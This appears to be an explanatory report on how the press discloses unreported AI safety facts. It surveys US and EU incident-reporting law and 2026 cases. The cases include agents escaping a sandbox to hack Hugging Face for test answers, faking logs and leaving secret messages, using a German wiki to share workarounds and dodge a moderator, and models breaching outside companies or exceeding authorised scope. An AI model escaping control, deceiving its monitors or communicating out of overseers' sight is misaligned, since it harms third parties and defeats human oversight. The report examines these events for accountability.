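# How journalism discloses AI safety facts that companies have not officially reported

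## What AI companies must report, and to whom

How much journalists can reveal about AI safety that companies have not officially reported depends on what the law requires companies to report, and to whom. In the United States, reporting duties written specifically for AI are recent and narrow, and the reports go to state offices, not to the public. The European Union's reporting duty is wider, but its reports are also confidential.

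In this report, a safety-relevant fact is one about an AI system or its developer that would change a reasonable outsider's estimate of the harm the system may do. Official reporting means telling a regulator or another public body about an event, voluntarily or because the law requires it, even if the information is never published. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers often run evaluations in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet.

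An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its operator had set, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Wei and Heim (2026), however, count near misses as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and note that by July 2025 the field had no consensus definition. Each reporting law has its own definition, usually much narrower, and a company has no duty under that law to report an event that falls outside it, even an alarming one.

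### The duties in force

The United States has no federal law specifically for developers of highly capable AI. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), describes a mix of new state laws and older rules on cyberattacks and personal data that apply to everyone, including AI companies. The table compares these with the European rule.

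| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | No. Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
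| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Same definition as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The report goes to the state, not the public |
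| US securities rule | Companies with publicly traded shares | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company judges it material | Investors, through a securities filing | Yes |
| State data-breach laws | Companies that suffer a breach | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies by state | The people affected and, in some cases, regulators | Those affected do |

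The Californian law matters most for the companies at the front of the field, and its wording repays a close look. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
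- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, committed without meaningful human oversight; or evasion of the developer's or user's control.

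Under this law, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone was hurt. The act's separate chapter protecting employees who raise concerns uses a slightly wider version of the same trigger, which also covers damage to property. Developers have almost no duty to report near misses, because only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is hurt.

When an event qualifies, the developer must tell the state only four things: the date, why the event qualifies, a short, plain description of it, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. Every frontier developer has this duty, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, can be penalized for failing to report. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

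Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. The act exempts developers' reports from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one by request. The legislature's stated reason is that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Cal OES and the attorney general may send reports to the legislature, the governor, federal bodies and state agencies. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents, which would probably include a count and some categories but no company names.

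Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are also closed to the public. Under SB 53, the public gets a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. Those documents describe a company's plans and a model's state at release, but they are not a log of what went wrong during testing.

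New York and Illinois have followed California closely. New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to the law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought most of the act into line with SB 53 but kept New York's shorter deadline. The consultancy KPMG lists the Department of Financial Services as the recipient of reports in New York and the state's emergency management agency as the administrator of the law in Illinois. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, so a developer with nothing to report in California will generally have nothing to report in New York either, despite the shorter deadline.

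Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that this class includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. A serious incident can be a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition includes many harms that no American state covers, some of which involve no physical injury.

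The reporting deadlines are in the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, not in Article 55 itself. Companies may sign the code to show compliance. A signatory sends its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Act's confidentiality rules cover these reports, but the Commission and member states can share them with non-EU governments that have signed confidentiality agreements. Separately, Article 73 requires reports on high-risk AI systems to go to national regulators. Outside the EU, Wei and Heim counted only China and South Korea as having incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025.

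Unlike the rules above, the two older American regimes require companies to inform people outside government. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule, a public company that judges a cybersecurity incident material must disclose its nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business. Because the rule protects investors, the test is the effect on the company, and a frightening event with little financial effect may not have to be disclosed. All 50 states also have data-breach laws, which apply when certain types of personal information are exposed. Neither regime covers how an AI model behaved unless the behaviour leads to a reportable breach.

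### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-known AI incident of 2026 shows how these rules work in practice. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the attack had come from agents built on its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing internally how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off and the models confined to a sandbox. The agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. California later alleged in a complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

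The public learned of the intrusion first from the victim, which had detected and stopped it, and then from the company responsible, rather than from a newsroom or a regulator. At the end of August, OpenAI and two outside research groups it had given access, METR and Redwood Research, provided a fuller account. OpenAI limited what the groups could examine. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they could review only 18 days of activity, ending on 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards had been.

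In *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the public broadcaster KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion to California. It argued that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Both reasons oversimplify the law. Three of the reporting triggers require a kind of harm that the intrusion did not cause, but the deception trigger requires no harm. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception trigger, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question.

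The case therefore depends on the deception trigger, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They found it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking on a set task in a controlled environment and, as far as anyone knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. Arnold and Llerena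 concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

The state took the same view with less hesitation. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He testified before the outside researchers published their report, which, by Mission Local's account, described agents that left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks a lot like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, so the later evidence makes the case for the deception element stronger than it was in July. The catastrophic-risk element is still open to argument. The statute's list of relevant conduct includes an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. Agents that managed both on a small scale have arguably demonstrated a raised risk of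 the large-scale version, but the same could be said of most gains in capability. The developer is the first to decide, in private, which reading is right.

The other duties fare little better:

- **Securities rule.** Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had publicly traded shares in July 2026, so the rule did not reach them.
- **Data-breach laws.** Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. If those held the types of personal information that state laws protect, the duty to notify people would ordinarily have fallen on Hugging Face, as the company that suffered the breach, and not on the developer whose agents caused it.
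- **New York's RAISE Act.** It was not yet in force, and its definition would have raised the same doubts as California's.
- **Article 55.** This is the likeliest candidate. The code of practice has a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and does not wait for an injury. OpenAI could still have argued that the damage was not serious enough, or that a model it had not placed on the European market fell outside the Act. Because the reports are confidential, a filing in Brussels would leave no trace that an outsider could check.

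An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg, according to KQED, that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident. That counts as official reporting, apparently voluntary, and the public knows of it only because the company disclosed it.

### Behaviour that triggers no duty

Unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, many troubling events in AI development have no outside victim with its own reasons to speak. The day before OpenAI linked its agents to that attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted material to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that OpenAI had paused the model. If such an event involves no stolen personal data, injury or loss to investors, none of the American rules in the table requires the company to report it unless the deception trigger applies. Merken and Scarcella write that a company that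 discovers alarming behaviour in testing "may have no clear obligation" to disclose it.

Two other rules come close to filling the gap. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive practices, which may include hiding known dangers while claiming a product is safe. Both are easier to use against a company that has said something untrue than against one that has said nothing about a failed test.

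KQED observed in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua. These are allegations, and the state's definition of lost control may be broader than the company's. If the figures are right, OpenAI did not disclose more than 50 incidents until investigators asked. The attorney general's office said it still did not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI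 over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

Arnold and Llerena attribute the gap to how the laws are designed. Incident reporting is meant to produce information, but the deception trigger applies only after someone has established that a model deceived its developer and that catastrophic risk has increased. Establishing those facts often requires the investigation that a report would prompt. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in a dangerous field, or expose a failure of safety or security. Proposals that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November would expand incident reporting, but they are not law.

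Such incidents become public when a company chooses to disclose them, an investigator demands information about them, or a reporter finds them. In September 2026, Reuters tied OpenAI to an incident the previous May in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website. The incident had not been public before, and according to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover it.

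## What counts as disclosure by the press

Press disclosure occurs when a newsroom checks a safety-relevant fact and publishes it before anyone else, including the company involved. The September 2026 report that tied OpenAI to the hijacked German website is an example. Much other AI news looks the same to a reader but does not qualify, because the company, a court or another newsroom had already published the fact.

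### The conditions

The fact must bear on safety. Otherwise any leak from an AI company would count, including the size of a funding round or the date of a product launch. A fact bears on safety if it would change a reasonable outsider's estimate of the harm a system may do, up or down. News that a model started an attack would count, and so would news that it stopped an attack unprompted. The fact can also be about the developer, for instance that it knew of a break-in for weeks before telling anyone.

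A fact counts as disclosed by the press only if the company had not already published it. Reporters sometimes find alarming test results in the long technical documents that developers release with their models. A front-page story about such a result is not a disclosure, even if it reaches far more people than the document did. A single article often mixes old facts with new ones, so it makes more sense to count facts than articles. If a company announces a break-in and a newspaper later finds that it lasted a week longer than the company admitted, the press disclosed only the extra week.

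The newsroom must have checked the fact. An anonymous post by someone who claims to work at an AI company may well be true, but readers cannot tell, and the company can ignore it. A newsroom gives readers a reason to believe the claim when it has a document, confirmation from the company or several sources with direct knowledge. Checking makes errors less likely but does not rule them out.

Finally, a report counts only if the newsroom published the fact first. Many outlets repeat any big AI story within a day or two, so counting all of them would greatly overstate how much the press discloses. It would also credit reporters with facts that a company or a victim had volunteered.

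A company can affect whether it or the press discloses a fact first. If a reporter sends questions about a break-in and the company publishes its own account before the article appears, that is company disclosure, even though the reporter caused it. A count of press disclosures therefore leaves out some of reporters' influence. When a company offers a newspaper an exclusive on something it has already decided to announce, that is also company disclosure, because the newspaper is only carrying the announcement.

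### Telling officials and telling the public

A company that learns of a safety-relevant fact decides separately whether to tell officials and whether to publish it. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Company published it | Company did not publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Company told officials | The Hugging Face intrusion, once OpenAI had acknowledged its part | The Gemini intrusions until 18 September 2026, by Google's account |
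| Company did not tell officials | Troubling test behaviour that a developer describes in a model's safety documents but has no duty to report | More than 50 of the 80-plus incidents in testing at OpenAI, until investigators asked, if California's allegations are right |

The press can disclose a fact only if the company has not made it public, but the company may already have reported it confidentially to a regulator. A confidential report leaves the public as uninformed as no report at all. A reporter who establishes that a company never published a fact has therefore not established that the company withheld it from regulators. That takes separate evidence, usually an answer from the company or the agency.

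Accusing a company of withholding a fact from regulators requires different proof and has different consequences from accusing it of withholding the fact from the public, though people often confuse the two. Withholding a fact from regulators can break the law if the event met a statutory definition and the reporting deadline passed, and a state can then seek a penalty. Withholding it from the public is usually legal. The complaint in that case is that people outside the company had a reason to know, which is a judgement about what the company owed them. Settling one accusation does not settle the other. For example, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion publicly even though, in the view of California's emergency office, it had no duty to report it.

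"Hid" also implies intent. In most cases the evidence shows only that a company knew something and did not publish it.

### The Gemini intrusions

The Gemini case meets all the conditions, although one of them is open to dispute. In May 2026 Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests how well AI models can hack, ran a capture-the-flag evaluation of Google's Gemini, in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve a piece of information. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, recounted that the target was software run by a fictional company inside a test environment. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular had unintentionally left the environment connected to the internet.

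Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a system belonging to the real company. In the other two intrusions, it searched the web for the company's name, found other businesses' login details in public repositories, and used them to enter those businesses' systems, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Gemini mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases when it realised it had reached real companies.

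Google says it learned only in July that its AI had broken into three outside systems. According to *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24, Irregular reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face intrusion became public, and told Google in late July. Google then investigated, informed the owners of the three systems and notified federal authorities, but made no public announcement.

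Google confirmed the intrusions only after The Wall Street Journal questioned the company, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. The Journal published its story on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice and roughly four months after the intrusions.

The Journal was plainly first, and it had checked the story with Google. Google had decided not to announce the intrusions, so the condition on prior publication is met. Some headlines, including the one in The Business Times, still credited Google with the disclosure. But Google was confirming facts to a newspaper that already had them, which is part of the newsroom's checking.

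#### Whether the fact was new enough to matter

Irregular disputes that the public learned anything important from the Gemini case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed similar intrusions linked to Irregular's tests over the summer. An Irregular spokesperson said the case came from the same issue and "does not represent a materially separate incident", according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*.

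Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incidents at four laboratories are mostly evidence about how laboratories manage suppliers, because they involved one supplier with a badly configured test environment. They would have been evidence about what the models can do if the four laboratories had independently lost control of four models. OpenAI had said that, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the test systems had live internet access while its models had been told they were in a simulation. Constantin concludes that a model which attacks aggressively inside what it takes to be an exercise is doing what the exercise requires.

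This is a fair correction to some of the coverage. For example, Moon's (2026) headline, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, used the word "escaped", but the article's summary attributed the hacking to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. Gemini did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet. Someone who already knew about the other three companies would have had little reason to think Gemini was more dangerous than before.

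They would have had more reason to revise their view of Google. Sabin noted that Google was one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed a security breach of this kind. Anyone who took its silence in August to mean that its models had not been involved in such a breach was wrong, and Google knew that they had been. The report also showed that the fault at Irregular had affected a fourth developer, which is some evidence of how much the industry depends on one tester. A source told Sabin's outlet, Axios, that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations about evaluations that typically used the internet. The fact therefore bears on safety mainly because of what it reveals about developers and their testing.

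#### Google's reason for not publishing

Google said it had kept the incidents private because they caused no damage, Gulf News reported, and it likened them to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outside researchers to find weaknesses in its systems and rewards them for reporting them. The comparison partly fits, since Google eventually told three companies about weak points in their security, and researchers in such schemes often stay quiet until the owner has fixed the flaw. But these companies had not invited anyone, and Gemini was not looking for flaws to report to them. The need for time to fix a flaw is also a better reason to withhold the victims' names or delay disclosure briefly than to never mention that Gemini was involved.

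Google also declined to call the episode misalignment, meaning an AI acting against its instructions, because it believed Gemini had mistaken real systems for part of the test. According to RMF24, Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, objected that Google had disclosed the incident too late and ruled out a more serious problem too quickly.

Google judged the incident by the harm done, which was apparently none, while von Arx was concerned with what the behaviour might indicate. An event can be a useful warning even if it harms nobody. On whether to publish, her argument is stronger, because Google and Irregular held the evidence for Google's reading. Outsiders have only Google's word for the most reassuring detail, that Gemini stopped by itself, and neither company named the victims or the version of Gemini involved. Google may have been right about the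 behaviour, but because it did not publish, outsiders were not in a position to dispute its reading.

No rule described earlier clearly required Google to publish. Nothing public suggests an injury, or that Gemini deceived its developer, so California's definition does not seem to apply. Google's parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so it falls under the American securities rule, but three intrusions without damage would hardly be material to its investors. Google therefore probably notified federal authorities voluntarily. If its account of that notice is accurate, it did not hide the matter from officials. It can still be accused of keeping the matter from the public, but that is a criticism of its judgement rather than its compliance with the law.

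### Disclosure by others

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency covered the announcement in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and newspapers carried the story widely from the next day. This was company disclosure, because Anthropic announced the facts before newspapers reported them.

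The same vendor was involved in both the Google and Anthropic cases and notified the two developers at about the same time. Anthropic published within days, while Google had published nothing seven weeks later. But Mythos 5 had put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems, so Anthropic could not as easily have given Google's reason for staying silent. In any company disclosure, including Anthropic's, the company decides which facts to include and how to describe them. If a newsroom later establishes a fact that the announcement left out, only that fact counts as disclosed by the press.

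Governments sometimes publish first, as Australia's did in a case involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Reporters can explain and question such an announcement, but the government decided to inform the public. If a reporter instead published a fact from a confidential government file, it would count as a press disclosure even though officials already knew it, because the newsroom would have made it public first.

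Researchers also publish their own findings. According to *Niewinny asystent?*, an article on the Polish news site GeekWeek, the AI testing company Trajectory Labs reported that agents had tried to break into the systems of the research organisation Epoch AI, and said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An article based on a published report like this is coverage of research. If a researcher instead takes unpublished findings to a newspaper, and the newspaper checks them and publishes first, that is press disclosure with the researcher as the source.

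Court filings are harder to classify because journalists are often the only outsiders who read them. California's complaint against OpenAI in November 2026 alleged a total of more than 80 incidents, including those OpenAI had already disclosed. Most people who know the figure learned it from the news, but the state published it first. A complaint also presents one side's allegations, and a reporter who quotes it accurately has checked only that the state made them. If the reporter then confirmed the figure with engineers who had seen the incident logs, that confirmation would be new information and considerably more useful to readers than the allegation.

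Most articles about a disclosure repeat earlier reporting. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), published by Android Authority three days after the Journal's report, cited the technology site Ars Technica, which had confirmed details of the Journal's story with Google. Such articles spread a fact without adding to it, and sometimes they distort it. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* used a Bloomberg story, but its headline called the victims AI companies, which Bloomberg's text does not support.

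Some follow-up reporting adds to the original story. The French news agency AFP obtained its own statement from Adkins, as Khaleej Times' *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026) shows, so readers no longer had to rely on the Journal alone. In the same round of questions, Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were one issue. According to Constantin, reporters had already identified Irregular in August as the vendor common to the first three, so the confirmation added only the vendor's own acknowledgement and Google's place on the list.

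### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The cases so far all involve something an AI system did, or tried to do, to somebody. The next involves a business decision and some test results, but no incident. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised, as Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

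The decision would not qualify by itself, because companies postpone products for many reasons and an outsider can infer little about danger from a missed launch date. The test results are more informative, because a model that oversteps its authorisation in testing might do the same in use. A reader who learns that a leading developer could not prevent this in its newest model has reason to revise their estimate of the risk from similar systems. Alongside those results, the decision is also informative, in OpenAI's favour, because it suggests that the company took them seriously enough to give up a planned release. Reuters credited the news to the Journal and not to an OpenAI announcement, which suggests that the Journal disclosed it before OpenAI did.

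Counting a press report of a failed test as a disclosure does not accuse the company of anything. Developers test models to find faults, and a careful developer should withhold a faulty model. A reasonable objection is that if every failed test counted, the category would fill up with evidence of safety procedures working, and companies that test thoroughly would look worse than those that barely test. This is a better reason to read a tally of disclosures carefully than to exclude failed tests from it, since a company with more disclosures may simply test more, or have more employees who talk to reporters.

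A definition limited to incidents would also leave out facts that the law does not require developers to publish. California requires a public transparency report only when a developer releases a model, and the summaries of internal risk that large developers send the state are confidential. The public therefore learns about a shelved model only from what the developer chooses to say and what reporters can find out.

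## How reporters obtain and confirm facts that a company holds

When a developer does not disclose a failed test or an agent that escaped, most of the evidence is on the company's own computers, and reporters cannot compel the company to release it. They need a source that the company does not control, such as an employee who talks, an internal document, a court record, a person whom the system harmed, or a trace that the system left on the open internet.

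### What each route can prove

Employees can describe things that no outsider could reconstruct, such as who knew about an event, when they knew, and what they argued about afterwards. But they usually see only part of it. An engineer may know that an alarm went off without knowing what the executives did about it. Many employees also insist on anonymity because they could be fired or sued for talking, and readers then cannot judge whether the person had a grudge or was in a position to know. Reporters try to make up for this by finding a second person with direct knowledge, which helps only if the two did not get their information from the same place, such as a manager who told them both.

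Documents preserve exact words and dates. An email shows that its author raised a concern on a certain day, and a reply shows that the recipient saw it, but neither shows whether the concern was justified or what anyone did next. Meta's leaked chatbot guidelines could show what the company allowed on paper but not how often its chatbots did it. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* relied on a company letter that Reuters had reviewed. The letter is good evidence of what OpenAI told lawmakers it was building, but it does not establish that the shutdown works. Reporters also have to allow for selection, because the source chooses which documents to hand over.

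Lawsuits and official investigations can bring out records that no employee would dare to copy. In a letter to OpenAI of 4 August 2026, state attorneys general (2026) listed records they were interested in, including all materials on any earlier unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model and on any case in which a model had left notes for future versions of itself. A reporter sees such material only if someone files it in open court or releases it, which can take years, and a judge may seal it. An internal email attached to California's complaint against OpenAI would be much better evidence than the allegations in the complaint, and so would testimony under oath, since a witness who lies can be prosecuted.

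People harmed by a system can say what happened to them, when, and what damage it did, but rarely which system was responsible or why it acted as it did. Hugging Face had security staff and logs, but OpenAI had to identify the intruders as its own agents. The moderator of the German wiki described below had far fewer resources and treated the agents' first posts as spam.

A company cannot withdraw the traces its AI system leaves on the open internet, and anyone can check them without trusting an anonymous source or the reporter. The traces show what the system did, but not what instructions it had, how it reasoned, or how much its developer knew. They can also be hard to connect to a particular company.

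### Two employees' warnings at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times published *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), which combined employees' accounts with internal messages. The article described emails that two OpenAI employees had sent to top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the article, the executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company then added no security measures.

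The evidence for these claims is uneven. The reporters had seen the messages in which the employees raised their worries, so that part is well supported. They did not make clear whether they had read the executives' answer or heard about it from the employees. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who may well be right but may not know everything the company did in response. The headline's "ignored" is a little strong, and "overruled" would be more accurate, since according to the article the executives replied and gave a reason. No one established that closer monitoring would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

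OpenAI's own technical report on that attack, published a month earlier, makes the employees' account more believable. The company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One was an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. In a letter to OpenAI, Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) noted a second alert on 5 July and said that the company had let evaluations continue after each. These automated alerts are separate from the emails and do not confirm the exchange with the executives, but they do show that OpenAI kept testing after at least two other warnings.

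The rest of the article, which the Indian news site DT Next carried in full, concerns ordinary software security and has better evidence. Researchers at Hacktron, a security company, said they told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. The break-in could have let them read employees' conversations on Slack. OpenAI at first objected to their approach. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" they had gone so far to make the point. The Times saw copies of those messages. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

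The other case came from the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy risks. The foundation had found a bug that exposed a user's entire private chat history on a compromised device. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report stalled in OpenAI's official scheme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI paid $500, fixed the bug and mentioned it in its release notes without giving details.

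Wardle and Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron both gave their names, so readers can weigh who they are and what they might gain. But they described flaws in OpenAI's corporate systems and in ChatGPT. The article treats these flaws and the poor monitoring of AI tests as one pattern of neglect, which is plausible but makes the article look more uniformly documented than it is. The claims about testing, which matter most for AI safety, depend largely on anonymous employees.

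An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them, and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. The claim of immediate action is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account or Stuckey's apology. Pusateri also said that OpenAI recognised a need "to move faster". In the remarks the article quotes, he neither confirmed nor denied the emails. OpenAI could have checked them against its own records, so the fact that he did not dispute them is weak evidence that they are genuine, but companies leave claims unanswered for many reasons.

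The Times also disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, and that both companies contest the claims. The lawsuit is a reason to read the newspaper's characterisations with some care, but it has much less bearing on what the emails contain.

### The German wiki incident

The Times relied on people inside OpenAI. The first evidence in the German wiki case came from outsiders who had no contact with the company's systems, and insiders became involved later.

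#### From the first edits to the discovery

In May 2026, AI agents began writing to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed web research tasks and were supposed to be able to read websites but not change them. They discovered that some old wiki software accepts edits through the same kind of request that a browser uses to fetch a page. They used the wiki to share with one another answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

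Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, drew the main dates from the researchers' report:

- **11 May:** agents post test edits on another wiki.
- **24 May:** agents start posting lists of links on DseWiki.
- **2 June:** a moderator notices and cleans up.
- **16 June:** activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the following week.
- **19 June:** agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order and start making backups under names beginning with ZZZ.
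- **22 June:** activity stops, apart from one last burst on 1 and 2 July.

Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have connected this activity with the company until late August. Sydney Von Arx, the head of Nightingale who later criticised Google over the Gemini intrusions, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher, had begun looking for other rogue agents after the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that nobody had tipped them off and they were not auditing OpenAI. They reasoned that agents allowed only to read the web would look for sites they could change with that access. They asked Kimi K3, an AI model, what kinds of software had this weakness, and its answers included early wikis. When they asked for specific examples, the software family behind DseWiki was near the top of the list.

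Von Arx and Slade Byrd told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki. They and two co-authors, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. In their report, they counted roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki and 18,000 across all the sites they had found, under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

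#### Whose agents they were

It was fairly easy to show that AI agents had made the edits. The agents worked faster than people can, concentrated on the sort of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models, and called themselves agents. Showing that they belonged to OpenAI was harder, and the researchers relied on three kinds of evidence.

About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". The names alone are weak evidence, because a prankster or a rival might well have chosen them. The server logs are somewhat better evidence, since about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service that OpenAI sometimes uses. But Azure has many other customers, so the logs are consistent with the edits coming from OpenAI but don't prove it.

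The third and most telling kind of evidence was a series of visits to the wiki from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco. They began on 21 June, the browsing looked human, and the editing stopped the next day. An impostor could have faked the names and rented space on Azure, but could hardly have arranged for OpenAI staff to visit just before the edits stopped. The visits also suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew about the activity in June, but they don't show who it was, how much that person understood, or whether anyone told the company's leadership. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI shut the agents down, but the inference is based on timing, and the moderator was also deleting pages that week.

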